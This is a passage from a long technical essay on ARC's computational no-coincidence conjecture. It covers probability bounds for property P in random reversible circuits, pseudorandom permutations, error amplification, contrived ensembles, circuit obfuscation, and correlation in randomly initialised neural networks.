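At $n = 10$ this is $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for $k = 4$ and $10^{-13}$ for $k = 10$. The imperfect mixing adds about $2^{nk}\varepsilon$, so an error of $\varepsilon = 2^{-3nk}$ is again more than small enough.

The sum in brackets is the start of the series for $e^\mu$, so the bound approaches $e^{-2^n}$ as $k$ grows. But it only gets close once $k/2$ exceeds $2^n$, which at $n = 10$ requires $k$ above 2,048. ARC's ensemble has too few circuits for $k$ to exceed about 710.

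The largest $k$ we can use depends on the number of gates. If the circuit has $n^3$ gates, placed one at a time on random wires, the theorem of Chen and colleagues allows $k$ of about $n/9$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each increase of $k$ by 2 lowers the bound by a factor of almost $2^n$, so the chance of P is at most about $2^{-n^2/18}$, again ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

### Circuits that have P for a visible reason

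No amount of work on the mixing theorems will get this bound down to $e^{-2^n}$, because some circuits in the ensemble have P by construction. Suppose that every gate in an ARC circuit happens to be the identity, except that the gates in the last layer negate all their bits. The circuit then negates its whole input and has P, however the wires are arranged. Each gate is the right one with chance 1 in 40,320, so

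$$\Pr[P] \ge 40{,}320^{-n^3}.$$

This exceeds $e^{-2^n}$ from $n = 16$ on.

The bound is very loose because it fixes all $n^3$ gates, while P requires only that one bit get through the circuit. Take one of the last $n$ input bits, which is 0 in every input that matters. The gate it enters may pass it on, unchanged or negated, to one of its three output wires, whatever the other two bits are. For each output wire and each choice of whether to negate, $4! \cdot 4! = 576$ of the 40,320 gates do this, which gives 3,456 gates in total and a chance of 3/35.

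If this happens in all $n^2$ layers, the bit reaches the end of the circuit intact. It lands among the last $n$ wires about a third of the time, and half of the time it arrives as a 1. The output then can't end in $n$ zeros, so P holds with a chance of at least about

$$\tfrac16\left(\tfrac{3}{35}\right)^{n^2}.$$

The table compares these figures for ARC's ensemble.

| $n$ | P by luck alone | Identity gates, then NOTs | One bit carried through | Upper bound from pairs |
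|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10^{-14}$ | $10^{-576}$ | $10^{-27}$ | 3% |
| 10 | $10^{-445}$ | $10^{-4,606}$ | $10^{-107}$ | 0.1% |
| 16 | $10^{-28,462}$ | $10^{-18,864}$ | $10^{-274}$ | 0.002% |
| 20 | $10^{-455,391}$ | $10^{-36,844}$ | $10^{-428}$ | 0.0001% |

When gates are placed one at a time, most of them don't touch the bit, and it gets through the circuit with probability about $e^{-0.9n^2}$. The upper bound of about $2^{-n^2/18}$ applies to the same ensemble, so with $n^3$ gates the exponent grows like $n^2$, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

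If luck contributes no more than $e^{-2^n}$, nearly all the circuits with P have it for a reason, well before $n$ reaches 16. At $n = 10$, circuits that carry a bit through outnumber those that have P by luck by about $10^{337}$ to 1. A list of the wires that the bit passes through, one per layer, is a short explanation of why these circuits have P. $V$ could do without the list by following each of the last $n$ input bits until some gate mixes it with others.

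This makes ARC's experiments less encouraging than they look. The small circuits with P that Neyman describes were drawn at random from those of depth $n$. With gates like ARC's, we should expect such circuits to have an obvious structure, because for $n = 5$ and five layers, a given bit gets through in the right way in about one in a million circuits, while P arises by chance in only about one in $10^{14}$. The experiments would therefore have come out much the same whether or not the conjecture is true, since they sample typical circuits with P and completeness is a claim about all of them.

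### Pseudorandom permutations

Hilton justified the rarity of P differently, calling it a very weak consequence of the conjecture that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom permutations.

The exact definition of pseudorandomness allows an efficient algorithm a negligible advantage, one smaller than 1 divided by any polynomial, in telling the permutation from a uniformly random one. *How to Construct Pseudorandom Permutations from Pseudorandom Functions* (Luby and Rackoff, 1988) builds a pseudorandom ensemble using ideas from the Data Encryption Standard. The construction splits the string into two halves, XORs one half with a pseudorandom function of the other, swaps their roles, and repeats this a few times. Each round is easy to invert, even when the function inside it isn't. He and O'Donnell showed that reversible circuits can carry out the construction, so if one-way functions exist,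 some ensemble of polynomial-size reversible circuits is pseudorandom.

But that ensemble is carefully designed, and for circuits of random gates there is only Gowers's conjecture. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues propose a cryptographic method that relies on a new assumption extending this conjecture. Their method obfuscates programs, rewriting them so that they still work but reveal nothing about how they work.

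Practical experience, as well as the algebra, supported the 4-wise conjecture of Hoory and his co-authors, which has since been disproved. Pairwise independence already defeats linear and differential attacks, two standard ways of breaking ciphers, and Gay and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that every known efficient attack on block ciphers fails once 4-wise independence holds. The counterexample by Dujmovic and colleagues is built from local rounds that may act on every wire at once. An ARC layer is also such a round, since each of its output bits depends on only three input bits.

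Bounding the probability of P doesn't require the conjecture, however. If the ensemble is four-wise independent with a small enough error, P holds with probability at most about $2 \cdot 4^{-n}$, even if an efficient algorithm can recognise the ensemble.

### How much time it takes to notice P

Hilton's inference also has a gap, because a polynomial-time algorithm may be unable to detect that a permutation has P. Finding a witness by sampling takes about $2^n$ queries even in a random permutation, so an algorithm that makes only polynomially many queries will almost always find none, whether or not the permutation has P.

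We can use this to build pseudorandom permutations that essentially always have P. We start with a pseudorandom permutation $G$ on $3n$ bits that is easy to compute in both directions, and group its outputs into blocks that share their first $2n$ bits. Each block contains one string ending in $n$ zeros, and we run $G$ backwards on it to find its input. If that input also ends in $n$ zeros, it is a witness, so we swap the string with another in the same block whose input does not end in $n$ zeros. Trying a handful of candidates is enough, because each fails with probability only $2^{-n}$.

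After these swaps, no witness is left, except with negligible probability. But the swaps affect only about $2 \cdot 2^n$ of the $2^{3n}$ strings, and a query hits one of them with probability at most about $2^{-n}$. If no polynomial-time algorithm can tell $G$ from a random permutation, none can tell the modified version from one either. So pseudorandomness in the usual sense is compatible with P holding almost all the time.

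The pair calculation rules out this construction because the second-moment bound needs an error well below $2^{-2n}$. The ensemble's error is about $2^{-n}$ even for single inputs, which is negligible in cryptography but too large here. It arises because a random permutation maps an input ending in $n$ zeros to an output ending in $n$ zeros with probability $2^{-n}$, and the modified permutation almost never does.

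To repair the inference, one would have to assume that random circuits withstand algorithms with time for about $2^n$ queries, or $2^{m/3}$, where $m$ is the number of wires. This assumption isn't outlandish, since the definition that He and O'Donnell use already allows the attacker much more time than it takes to run the circuit. They also report that Gowers asked about an even stronger attacker, who receives the complete table of a permutation's inputs and outputs and has to decide whether some reversible circuit with at most, say, $m^5$ gates could have produced it. An attacker with the whole table could look up whether P holds. But nobody has proved this kind of security for random circuits, and ARC doesn't need it to conclude that P is rare, because the calculation with pairs makes no assumption about attackers.

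## Setting the verifier's error rate and ruling out contrived distributions

Circuits in ARC's ensemble almost never have P, so the circuits that $V$ must accept for completeness are a small part of the 1% it may accept, at most a tenth at $n = 10$. $V$ can also accept circuits that lack P but have some unusual structure that could have produced P, as long as the total stays within 1%.

Hilton says this allowance matters because 99% of random objects look random, but not 100%. His example is a long random string of bits. If the string has ten million bits, we can be very confident that between 49.9% and 50.1% of them are zeros, and that 0s and 1s never alternate for 3,162 places in a row. Each claim fails for some strings, but for fewer than one in a billion. With the allowance, $V$ only has to detect that a circuit fails some test of this kind in a way that could lead to P, rather than determine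 whether the circuit really has P.

### Lowering the error rate

Neyman calls the 99% figure a "kind-of lazy" choice that let ARC state a bold conjecture without working out how the error should depend on $n$. He says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false even at 99%. He himself suspects that $V$ could be right about all but an exponentially small share of circuits. He also suspects that any error rate $\varepsilon$ is possible if the advice or the running time may grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, perhaps exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$. At a lower error rate, $V$ can accept fewer structured circuits without checking them, and has to check more carefully whether their structure could lead to P.

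In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Glauber De Bona looked for a general way to reduce a verifier's error rate below 1%. He used the version of the conjecture in which the 99% refers only to circuits without P. Let $M$ be the set of circuits without P that $V$ wrongly accepts for some advice string. If the conjecture is true, $M$ contains at most 1% of the circuits without P.

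1. Every circuit in $M$ has a short certificate of its membership, consisting of a witness and an advice string that $V$ accepts. So $M$ is in NP.
2. Deciding whether a circuit lacks P is as hard as any problem in NP. There is therefore a reduction $f$, a polynomial-time algorithm that turns each circuit $C$ into a circuit $f(C)$ that lacks P exactly when $C$ is in $M$.
3. Build a new verifier $V_1$ that takes two advice strings. It accepts $C$ only if $V$ accepts $C$ with one of them and $f(C)$ with the other.
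4. If $C$ has P, it is not a mistake, so $f(C)$ has P too. $V$ accepts both circuits with suitable advice, and $V_1$ meets the completeness demand.
5. If $C$ is one of $V$'s mistakes, $f(C)$ lacks P. $V_1$ repeats the mistake only if $V$ is also wrong about $f(C)$.

So far $V_1$ is at least as good as $V$, but it might make exactly the same mistakes. To rule this out, De Bona adds an assumption that he calls Reduction-Regularity. It says that there is a fixed $\delta > 0$ such that, for every NP set containing at most 1% of the circuits without P, some reduction sends at least a share $\delta$ of that set to circuits outside it. The error rate of $V_1$ is then at most $0.01(1-\delta)$, and after $m$ rounds it is at most

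$$0.01\,(1-\delta)^m.$$

With $\delta = 10\%$, 22 rounds bring the error below 0.1%, and 88 rounds bring it below one in a million.

If $f$ takes about $s^\gamma$ steps on a circuit of size $s$, each round multiplies the exponent in the verifier's running-time bound by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 2$, the exponent is about four million times larger after 22 rounds. The verifier still runs in polynomial time for any fixed $\varepsilon$, but the bound grows exponentially in a power of $1/\varepsilon$, so De Bona's argument doesn't prove NP = coNP by letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero. He notes that even this bound is optimistic, because it holds only if the reductions don't get slower from round to round.

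### Where the amplification depends on the ensemble

The five steps work for any ensemble. Only Reduction-Regularity involves probabilities, and it is a strong condition on them. Soundness limits $V$'s mistakes on circuits drawn from the ensemble, but $f(C)$ is the output of a translation algorithm. The circuits that $f$ can produce might together have negligible probability under the ensemble, in which case $V$ could be wrong about all of them and still be sound.

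To see how this could happen, suppose $V$'s error rate is below 0.9%, and modify $V$ so that it also accepts any circuit with an unusually short description. The advice is a program and its input, together at least ten bits shorter than the circuit's ordinary description, and $V$ runs the program for a limited time to check whether it prints the circuit. There are so few short strings that fewer than one in 1,000 of ARC's circuits have such a description, so $V$'s error rate stays below 1%. But a reduction usually makes circuits longer, and then the program for $f$ with $C$ as its input is a short description of $f(C)$. $V$ accepts every such $f(C)$, so the additional check in $V_1$ never catches a mistake.

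This doesn't refute Reduction-Regularity, which allows a reduction that runs for longer than $V$'s time limit. But the reductions might then have to get slower in each round. The example also relies on ARC's ensemble being uniform over circuits of a given shape. If the ensemble consisted of the outputs of reductions, $V$ couldn't accept them all without exceeding its allowed error rate.

De Bona considers a similar worry, that circuits with the structure that fools $V$ might always turn into other circuits with that structure. He suggests translating through an intermediate problem, such as satisfiability, to remove that structure, but the resulting circuits would still have structure from the translation itself. He concedes that the plausibility of his assumption might depend on the distribution over circuits, but finds it quite reasonable and thinks experiments might support it.

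Hilton replied that he didn't see why the assumption should be true. He found the amplified conjecture plausible anyway, and said that even a proof of the amplification without extra assumptions wouldn't make him much less confident in the principle.

De Bona then mentioned a stronger assumption under which the running time might grow only in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Neyman pointed out that ARC's ensemble has about $10^{6{,}414}$ circuits at $n = 10$, all equally likely, so a verifier with an error rate below $10^{-6{,}414}$ makes no mistakes. Reaching that rate would multiply the running time by only about 20,000, and in general by a polynomial factor. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP. Neyman thinks it unlikely that anyone could show this easily. De Bona answered that his estimate again needs reductions that don't slow down, an assumption he called quite optimistic.

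### Ensembles built to defeat the verifier

A contrived ensemble can remove the verifier's allowance for error even if the 99% figure stays the same. One reader of ARC's post imagined an ensemble in which P holds exactly 1% of the time. Suppose also that every circuit has a positive probability. $V$ must accept the 1% of draws that have P (completeness) and can accept no more than that (soundness). Accepting any other circuit, however improbable, would push the total above 1%. $V$ would therefore have to decide P without error, and NP would equal coNP.

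ARC replied that it is interested in natural distributions, such as the one in its footnote, for which it believes P is exceptionally rare. This excludes the reader's example. The example also stops being a problem under De Bona's wording, because $V$ may then err on 1% of the circuits without P. But there are other contrived ensembles that neither fix handles.

If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, then every verifier that meets the completeness requirement makes mistakes at infinitely many sizes $n$, since a finite number of mistakes could be corrected by hand. We can list all these verifiers and, for each $n$, pick one that makes a mistake at that size and give a circuit it wrongly accepts a probability of 2%. If we pick each verifier infinitely often, each one exceeds the 1% limit infinitely often. The conjecture is then false for this ensemble, even if P never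 occurs in it.

Nobody would draw circuits this way, because choosing each one requires searching for a verifier's mistakes. We could therefore require a natural ensemble to be efficiently samplable, but even that is probably not enough. Let $G$ be a pseudorandom generator that stretches a seed of $n$ bits to $2n$ bits. For each string $r$ of $2n$ bits, there is a reversible circuit that leaves its input unchanged if the first block $x$ satisfies $G(x) = r$, and otherwise flips every bit of the last block. As in the proof that deciding P is coNP-hard, this circuit has P exactly when no seed produces $r$.

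We sample a circuit from the ensemble by choosing a random seed $s$ and setting $r = G(s)$. Each circuit then has about $2^n$ witnesses, as many as we expect from a random permutation, and finding one means inverting $G$. Soundness requires $V$ to reject 99% of these circuits. But $G$ produces at most $2^n$ of the $2^{2n}$ possible strings, so for almost every random $r$ the circuit has P and $V$ must accept it given suitable advice. $V$ would therefore use advice to distinguish the outputs of $G$ from random strings. Complexity theorists have conjectured that for some generators even tests with advice cannot do this. If they are right and $G$ is such a generator, no verifier exists for this ensemble.

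Checking how well the contrived ensemble mixes would expose it, because nearly every input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. But a mixture could draw from ARC's ensemble 97% of the time and from the contrived one 3% of the time. $V$ is still allowed to accept only 1% of the mixture's circuits, and therefore at most a third of the contrived ones, which is enough to break $G$. The mixture's outputs differ from those of ARC's ensemble by at most 3% in total variation distance. A natural ensemble therefore needs a mixing error well below 1%.

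### Same permutations, different circuits

Even perfect mixing would not be sufficient. The mixing theorems and P concern only the permutation a circuit computes, whereas $V$ takes the circuit's gates as input. Many circuits compute the same permutation, since we can insert a gate followed by its inverse anywhere without changing what the circuit does.

Suppose we modify ARC's ensemble by finding a witness for each circuit and appending $2n$ pairs of gates that encode the witness's $2n$ free bits, with two NOT gates in a row for a 1 and two identity gates for a 0. Each pair cancels, so the permutations and the probability of P stay the same. But $V$ can now read the witness off the last gates, check it and reject the circuit. This makes the conjecture trivial, and no test that only queries the circuits could reveal why.

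The same trick can make a sound verifier unsound. Suppose $V$ accepts every circuit whose mix of gates is far from typical, which is harmless in ARC's ensemble. If we add enough cancelling pairs of NOT gates to every circuit, $V$ accepts all of them. So two circuit ensembles may need different verifiers even if they produce the same distribution over permutations.

Canetti, Chamon and colleagues make this distinction in *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing* because their attackers can read the whole circuit. They show that if Gowers's pseudorandomness conjecture is true, an efficient attacker can learn little about a long random circuit's permutation from its gates when one sufficiently long stretch is missing. Even if the attacker can query the complete circuit, they can't tell whether the remaining gates belong to it or were drawn separately. $V$ sees every gate,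 so the conjecture alone doesn't limit what $V$ can learn from them.

To go further, Canetti and colleagues need a new assumption about circuits chosen at random from all those of a certain length that compute a given permutation. Suppose we cut a circuit in two and insert a random circuit $R$ at the cut, followed by its inverse. The first part now ends with $R$, and the second begins with its inverse. We then replace each part with a random longer circuit for the same permutation. They assume that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from a random long circuit for the original permutation. Each part alone computes a pseudorandom permutation, even though the whole may do something very simple. They acknowledge that nobody may be able to refute this assumption efficiently even if it is false, because nobody knows how to sample such circuits efficiently.

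### Hiding structure by local rewriting

Canetti and colleagues propose hiding a circuit's structure through many small random changes, each of which preserves the permutation the circuit computes. A change might insert a gate and its inverse, swap two neighbouring gates that act on different wires, or replace a short stretch of gates with another that does the same thing. They compare the process to heating a material until it loses its original arrangement. The number of wires stays the same, while the number of gates grows by a polynomial factor. They describe candidate procedures and argue that these are secure, but do not prove it.

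Completeness covers every circuit that such a procedure could produce from a circuit with P. $V$ can recognize many of these from the permutation they compute. For example, if someone disguises the circuit that negates every bit, $V$ can run the result on a single input and check that every bit flips. A typical random circuit passes this test with probability only $2^{-3n}$, so $V$ can accept any circuit that passes, regardless of its gates.

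The disguise is a bigger threat when the permutation also looks random, as with the pseudorandom permutation whose witnesses we removed by swapping outputs. Its circuit has P, but an efficient algorithm can't distinguish the permutation from a random one using queries alone. If local rewriting works as hoped, reading the gates won't help the algorithm either.

A short explanation still exists, because the advice can be the history of the rewriting in reverse, which has polynomial length because the rewriting took polynomial time. Each step involves only a few gates on a few wires, so $V$ can check it by trying every setting of those wires. The last step gives $V$ the original circuit, where the swaps that remove the witnesses are visible. $V$ also stays sound if it accepts only histories that lead to a much smaller circuit, because large random circuits have been proved to almost never have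 much smaller equivalents. Finding the history may be impossible in practice, but the conjecture only requires that it exist.

ARC says that standard analysis of a real neural network would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated its weights. It plans to get around this by recording structure as training adds it. For a trained network, this record would serve the same purpose as the rewriting history.

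A circuit chosen at random from all the circuits for a given permutation comes with no history, and a short one may not exist. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* implies that, unless NP = coNP, some pairs of circuits compute the same permutation but are not connected by any short chain of local changes. A counterexample to the conjecture would need both a permutation that looks random when queried and gates that no short chain of local changes connects to a revealing circuit.

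ARC's current best guess is that the advice should use certain kinds of compression, which are broader than a history and based on a measure called sophistication. The sophistication of a string is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. Applied to circuits, the advice would specify another ensemble in which $C$ is typical. For the circuit that leaves its first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the rest, it would specify the ensemble of all such circuits. $V$ would calculate that P holds with probability about 37% in that ensemble, and accept.

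### Circuits drawn at random from those with P

A reader asked ARC why a circuit drawn uniformly from all depth-$n$ circuits with P should have a short explanation. Neyman cited ARC's experiments, in which small circuits with P had an obvious structure. For large circuits, he could offer only the intuition behind Gowers's principle.

However, the most common cause of P may change as circuits grow. At $n = 20$, the proved lower and upper bounds on the chance of P in ARC's ensemble are about $10^{-428}$ and one in a million. Any cause with a probability well inside this range would account for nearly all large circuits with P, and it might be much harder to see than a bit passing along a wire. The experiments could also have missed it because it might need more wires than a small circuit has.

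### Truths without a reason

Another reader thought the no-coincidence principle was almost certainly false, because some mathematical facts are true for no reason. He cited Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that the quickest way to find out what a simple system will do is often to run it. He also cited patterns that hold for a very long time before they break, and Gödel's speed-up theorem, which shows that some short theorems have only astronomically long proofs.

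His example of such a pattern, Skewes's number, supports ARC's position more than his own. The logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to $x$. The estimate is too high for every $x$ that anyone has checked, yet it is too low somewhere below $10^{317}$. The pattern would be an outrageous coincidence if each $x$ were a separate coin flip, but there is a reason for it. The function really estimates a count that includes the squares of primes at half weight, so it tends to overshoot the number of primes. The overshoot is small enough for random-looking fluctuations to exceed it occasionally, so the same reason also leads us to expect the exceptions.

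In reply to the point about long proofs, Hilton said that a reason can be a heuristic argument, and that $V$ has no built-in proof system. He mentioned the mathematician John Conway's word "probvious" for statements with a convincing heuristic argument. The reader objected that any system of heuristic arguments would have its own Gödel statements.

The 1% allowance is a better defence. A circuit that checks whether its input is a proof of a contradiction from some list of axioms can be made reversible in the usual way. The resulting circuit has P exactly when no proof of the input length derives a contradiction from the axioms, which may be very hard to prove. But such circuits almost never occur in ARC's ensemble, so $V$ can accept them all within the 1% allowance, without determining whether the axioms are consistent.

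One could also try to imitate Gödel by building a circuit that has P exactly when $V$ rejects it for every advice string. The circuit would have to simulate $V$ reading the circuit itself, but $V$ normally takes more steps than the circuit has gates, so the simulation wouldn't fit. If it did, $V$ could accept the circuit and be wrong about a single rare circuit.

Computational irreducibility is harder to answer. The reader imagined a program with a 15,000-bit description that is still running after 15,000 steps and never stops, for no reason that anyone could state. He argued that most truths are like this, and that mathematicians rarely notice because they choose to study statements they find beautiful. *Explaining Necessary Truths* (Kardeş and DeDeo, 2025) gives another reason not to rely too much on the feeling that every fact has a reason. It argues that people explain a mathematical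 truth through the simplifying steps they discover while working it out, and that when there are none, they treat avoiding a mistake they had made and corrected as the reason for the result.

Hilton answers with the same counting argument that led ARC to choose P. Many programs never halt, so one more needs no explanation, whereas no circuit should have P by chance alone. This answers the reader's example, but it doesn't show that every circuit with P has a short explanation. A circuit might have P because of a pattern in its gates that is far from random but takes exponentially many steps to describe or check. In effect, the conjecture is that no such circuits exist.

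### Attempts to settle the conjecture

Nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation of the conjecture by December 2026. De Bona observed that the conjecture would be true if NP equalled coNP, so refuting it would show that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP. He is nevertheless inclined to think that it is false.

No one can refute the conjecture by describing an infinite family of circuits and proving that they all have P. The proof is a single finite text that covers the whole family, so it can serve as the advice for each member, and $V$ can safely accept any circuit that comes with a valid proof of P. Neyman agreed, but pointed out that this applies only to constructive refutations. Someone might still prove that every verifier misses some circuit with P without exhibiting such a circuit.

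ARC also conjectured that estimating a computation's average output from its structure can always beat running it on random inputs by a logarithmic factor. This strengthens ARC's matching sampling principle, the claim that such an estimate can be at least as good as sampling. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, found estimates that beat sampling by this factor in several cases, including for the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. In 2026, when they had worked on the topic for about six months and were about to release their work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in the proof checker Lean. The counterexample disproves only a version of the conjecture about algorithms that make queries, but it makes the main conjecture very likely false.

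The counterexample is itself a purpose-built ensemble of many layers of random maps, with the inputs sorted into groups that merge from one layer to the next. But Hilton and colleagues are confident that it poses a fundamental obstacle rather than exploiting a loophole in the wording. They consider it only weak evidence against the matching sampling principle and ARC's wider programme, and it has no direct bearing on whether circuits with P have short explanations. They also regret spending about a person-year on a formal problem that AI systems could predictably have solved for them soon. The no-coincidence conjecture is just as formal, and AI systems could help by proposing verifiers for ARC's ensemble and searching for circuits that defeat them. Neither task requires settling P versus NP.

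## Using randomly initialised neural networks as the ensemble

ARC uses reversible circuits as a stand-in for neural networks, which are what it wants to explain. In October 2025 (revised January 2026), Dunbar and Aaronson proposed using untrained neural networks with random weights, an ensemble closer to that target. Many of these networks give nearly the same output on every input, a problem ARC also met with ordinary circuits. Whether a network does this depends almost entirely on its activation function.

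### Width, depth, weights and activation

The networks in question take a list of $n$ numbers and pass it through a series of layers. Each layer has $n$ units, called neurons. The number $n$ is the network's *width*, and the number of layers, $\ell$, is its *depth*. A neuron first applies a fixed function $\sigma$, the *activation function*, to each number $z_j$ from the layer before. It then multiplies each result by a weight and adds up:

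$$z_i' = \sum_{j=1}^n W_{ij}\,\sigma(z_j).$$

The first layer is applied directly to the inputs, without the activation function, and the sums in the last layer are the outputs. Two common activation functions are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. Without an activation function, the whole network would be a linear map.

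In *Wide Neural Networks at Initialization can be Random Functions*, an early draft of their paper, Dunbar and Aaronson draw every weight independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0. After the first layer, the variance is $1/(n\langle\sigma^2\rangle)$, where the angle brackets denote an average over a standard Gaussian variable. This variance keeps each neuron's weighted sum at a typical size of 1 in every layer. For ReLU, it matches Kaiming initialisation, a standard way to set a network's weights before training. They leave out biases, the constants that many networks add to each sum.

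### How the correlation of two inputs changes

If two inputs $x$ and $y$ are each scaled so that their squared entries add up to $n$, then over the random weights, a first-layer neuron's weighted sums on $x$ and $y$ are Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation $k = (x \cdot y)/n$. For strings of +1s and −1s that differ in $d$ places, $k = 1 - 2d/n$.

Now hold this layer fixed and draw the weights of the next one. A neuron there again has Gaussian sums on $x$ and $y$, and their correlation is

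$$\frac{1}{n\langle\sigma^2\rangle}\sum_{j=1}^n \sigma(z_j(x))\,\sigma(z_j(y)).$$

This is an average over $n$ neurons, so in a wide layer it is close to its expected value. The new correlation then depends only on the old one:

$$C(k) = \frac{\langle \sigma(u)\,\sigma(v)\rangle}{\langle\sigma^2\rangle},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are standard Gaussian numbers with correlation $k$. Applying $C$ once per layer tells us how alike the network's outputs on $x$ and $y$ will be.

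Hermite polynomials make $C$ easy to understand. The first four are $1$, $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$, and any reasonable activation function is a sum of them, $\sigma = \sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{He}_i$. Their useful property is that $\langle \mathrm{He}_i(u)\,\mathrm{He}_j(v)\rangle$ is zero when $i \neq j$ and $i!\,k^i$ when $i = j$. All the cross terms in $C$ therefore vanish, which leaves

$$C(k) = w_0 + w_1k + w_2k^2 + w_3k^3 + \dots, \qquad w_i = \frac{i!\,a_i^2}{\langle\sigma^2\rangle}.$$

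The coefficients are nonnegative, and they add up to 1 because $C(1) = 1$ (identical inputs stay identical). So $C(k)$ is a weighted average of $1, k, k^2, k^3, \ldots$ The first coefficient, $w_0 = \langle\sigma\rangle^2/\langle\sigma^2\rangle$, is zero exactly when the activation function has mean zero under a Gaussian.

Suppose it does. When $k$ lies between −1 and 1, the remaining powers of $k$ beyond the first are smaller in magnitude than $k$, so the correlation shrinks in every layer and tends to 0 unless $w_1 = 1$. If $w_1 = 1$, $\sigma$ is linear and the correlation never changes, which is the counterpart of a circuit built only from XOR gates.

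If the mean isn't zero, even uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of $w_0$ after one layer, and the correlation converges to a positive value with depth. That value is 1 if the slope of $C$ at 1 is at most 1, and otherwise it is between 0 and 1. It follows that the outputs of a wide, deep random network are nearly independent exactly when its activation function is nonlinear and has mean zero under a Gaussian, which is Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem.

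Joudaki and Hofmann (2024) had already proved, in *Emergence of Globally Attracting Fixed Points in Deep Neural Networks*, that every nonlinear activation function drives the correlation to a single non-negative fixed point, and had given rates of convergence. Dunbar and Aaronson added the correction for finite width and the link to ARC's conjecture.

### ReLU, tanh and a shifted ReLU

For ReLU there is an exact formula:

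$$C(k) = \frac{\sqrt{1-k^2} + k\,(\pi - \arccos k)}{\pi}.$$

Uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of $1/\pi$, or 0.32, after one layer. The slope of $C$ is $1 - \arccos(k)/\pi$, which reaches 1 only at $k = 1$, so the correlation climbs all the way to 1. It does so slowly, with the angle between the two lists of outputs shrinking roughly like $3\pi/\ell$. (Joudaki and Hofmann's table gives the slope at 1 as 0.95 and calls the convergence exponential, which looks like a numerical slip.)

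The tanh function is symmetric about the origin, so its mean is zero. The average of $\tanh^2$ is 0.394, and $a_1$ equals the average slope of tanh, which is $1 - 0.394 = 0.606$. This gives

$$w_1 = \frac{0.606^2}{0.394} \approx 0.93.$$

Near zero, then, each layer shrinks the correlation by about 7%, and it takes nearly ten layers to halve it.

Subtracting ReLU's mean, $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$, fixes the problem. The subtraction removes $w_0$ and scales up the other coefficients, so $w_1$ rises from 0.5 to 0.73. Each layer then reduces a small correlation by 27%, so the shifted ReLU does better than tanh. The table assumes very wide layers and a starting correlation of 0.5, which is the correlation between two strings of +1s and −1s that differ in a quarter of their places.

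| Activation | After 1 layer | 5 layers | 10 layers | 50 layers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| tanh | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Shifted ReLU | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.05 | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0 |

Some activation functions have limits in between. Joudaki and Hofmann put the limit at 0.76 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and at 0.60 for ELU. They also analysed layer normalisation and residual connections, two standard components of modern networks. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers in a layer to have mean 0 and variance 1. Placed after the activation, it performs the same subtraction as the shifted ReLU, so the limit becomes 0 for any nonlinear activation. Residual connections, which carry part of the previous layer's signal past the activation, do not change the limit but slow the approach to it. If they carry half the variance,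 a tanh network loses only about 3.5% of a small correlation per layer.

Nearly identical inputs need extra depth. The slope of the tanh map at $k = 1$ is 1.18, so the gap between the correlation and 1 can grow by at most 18% per layer. Two strings of 1,000 entries that differ in one place start with a gap of 0.002, so their correlation takes at least 34 layers to fall to 0.5. The number of layers needed grows like $\log n$, which is the depth Dunbar and Aaronson chose for their conjecture.

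### How nearly independent the outputs are

The theorem has a weaker foundation than the mixing theorems for circuits because it relies on an expansion in powers of $1/n$ from a 2022 book by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, and drops the terms of order $1/n^2$ and higher. It also covers only a fixed set of inputs as $n$ and $\ell$ grow. Dunbar and Aaronson conjecture that the width probably has to grow exponentially with the depth for the dropped terms to stay small. Networks with depth of order $\log n$ can meet this condition, but the dependence is then only polynomially small in networks of polynomial size. It is exponentially small in reversible circuits of polynomial size, which Dunbar and Aaronson count as a remaining advantage of ARC's ensemble.

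The leftover dependence is easy to see in a tanh network. The formula for $C$ replaced an average over $n$ neurons with its expected value. For two unrelated inputs, this ignores a random error with variance about $1/n$ in each layer. Each layer also passes on a share $0.93^2 \approx 0.87$ of the variance it receives, so the total settles at about $7.5/n$. In a particular network of width 100, the correlation of two unrelated inputs is therefore typically about 0.27 in magnitude, rather than 0. At width 10,000 it is about 0.027.

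This barely affects a single output neuron, but the effect accumulates over many outputs. If a neuron's outputs on two inputs were independent, their product, averaged over all $n$ neurons, would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. In a deep tanh network, the standard deviation is almost three times as large at every width. So if the network has as many outputs as hidden neurons, the total variation distance from independence doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, even for two inputs. It shrinks only if the hidden layers are much wider than the output layer.

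As with circuits, the network's outputs can look independent only on a limited number of inputs. A network with 50 layers of width 100 has 500,000 weights, and its outputs on 5,000 inputs are 500,000 numbers. On any larger set of inputs, the outputs the network can produce form a surface of lower dimension than the space of all output values, and independent outputs would almost surely not lie on that surface.

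### The network conjecture and its count

The published version of the paper ends with a formal conjecture. Its networks have $n$ inputs, $n$ outputs, hidden layers of width $n$, Gaussian weights and tanh activations, and their depth is proportional to $\log n$. The property that replaces P is that no input of +1s and −1s gives an output whose $n$ numbers are all negative. The completeness and soundness requirements are the same as in ARC's conjecture, with networks in place of circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson say they are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true.

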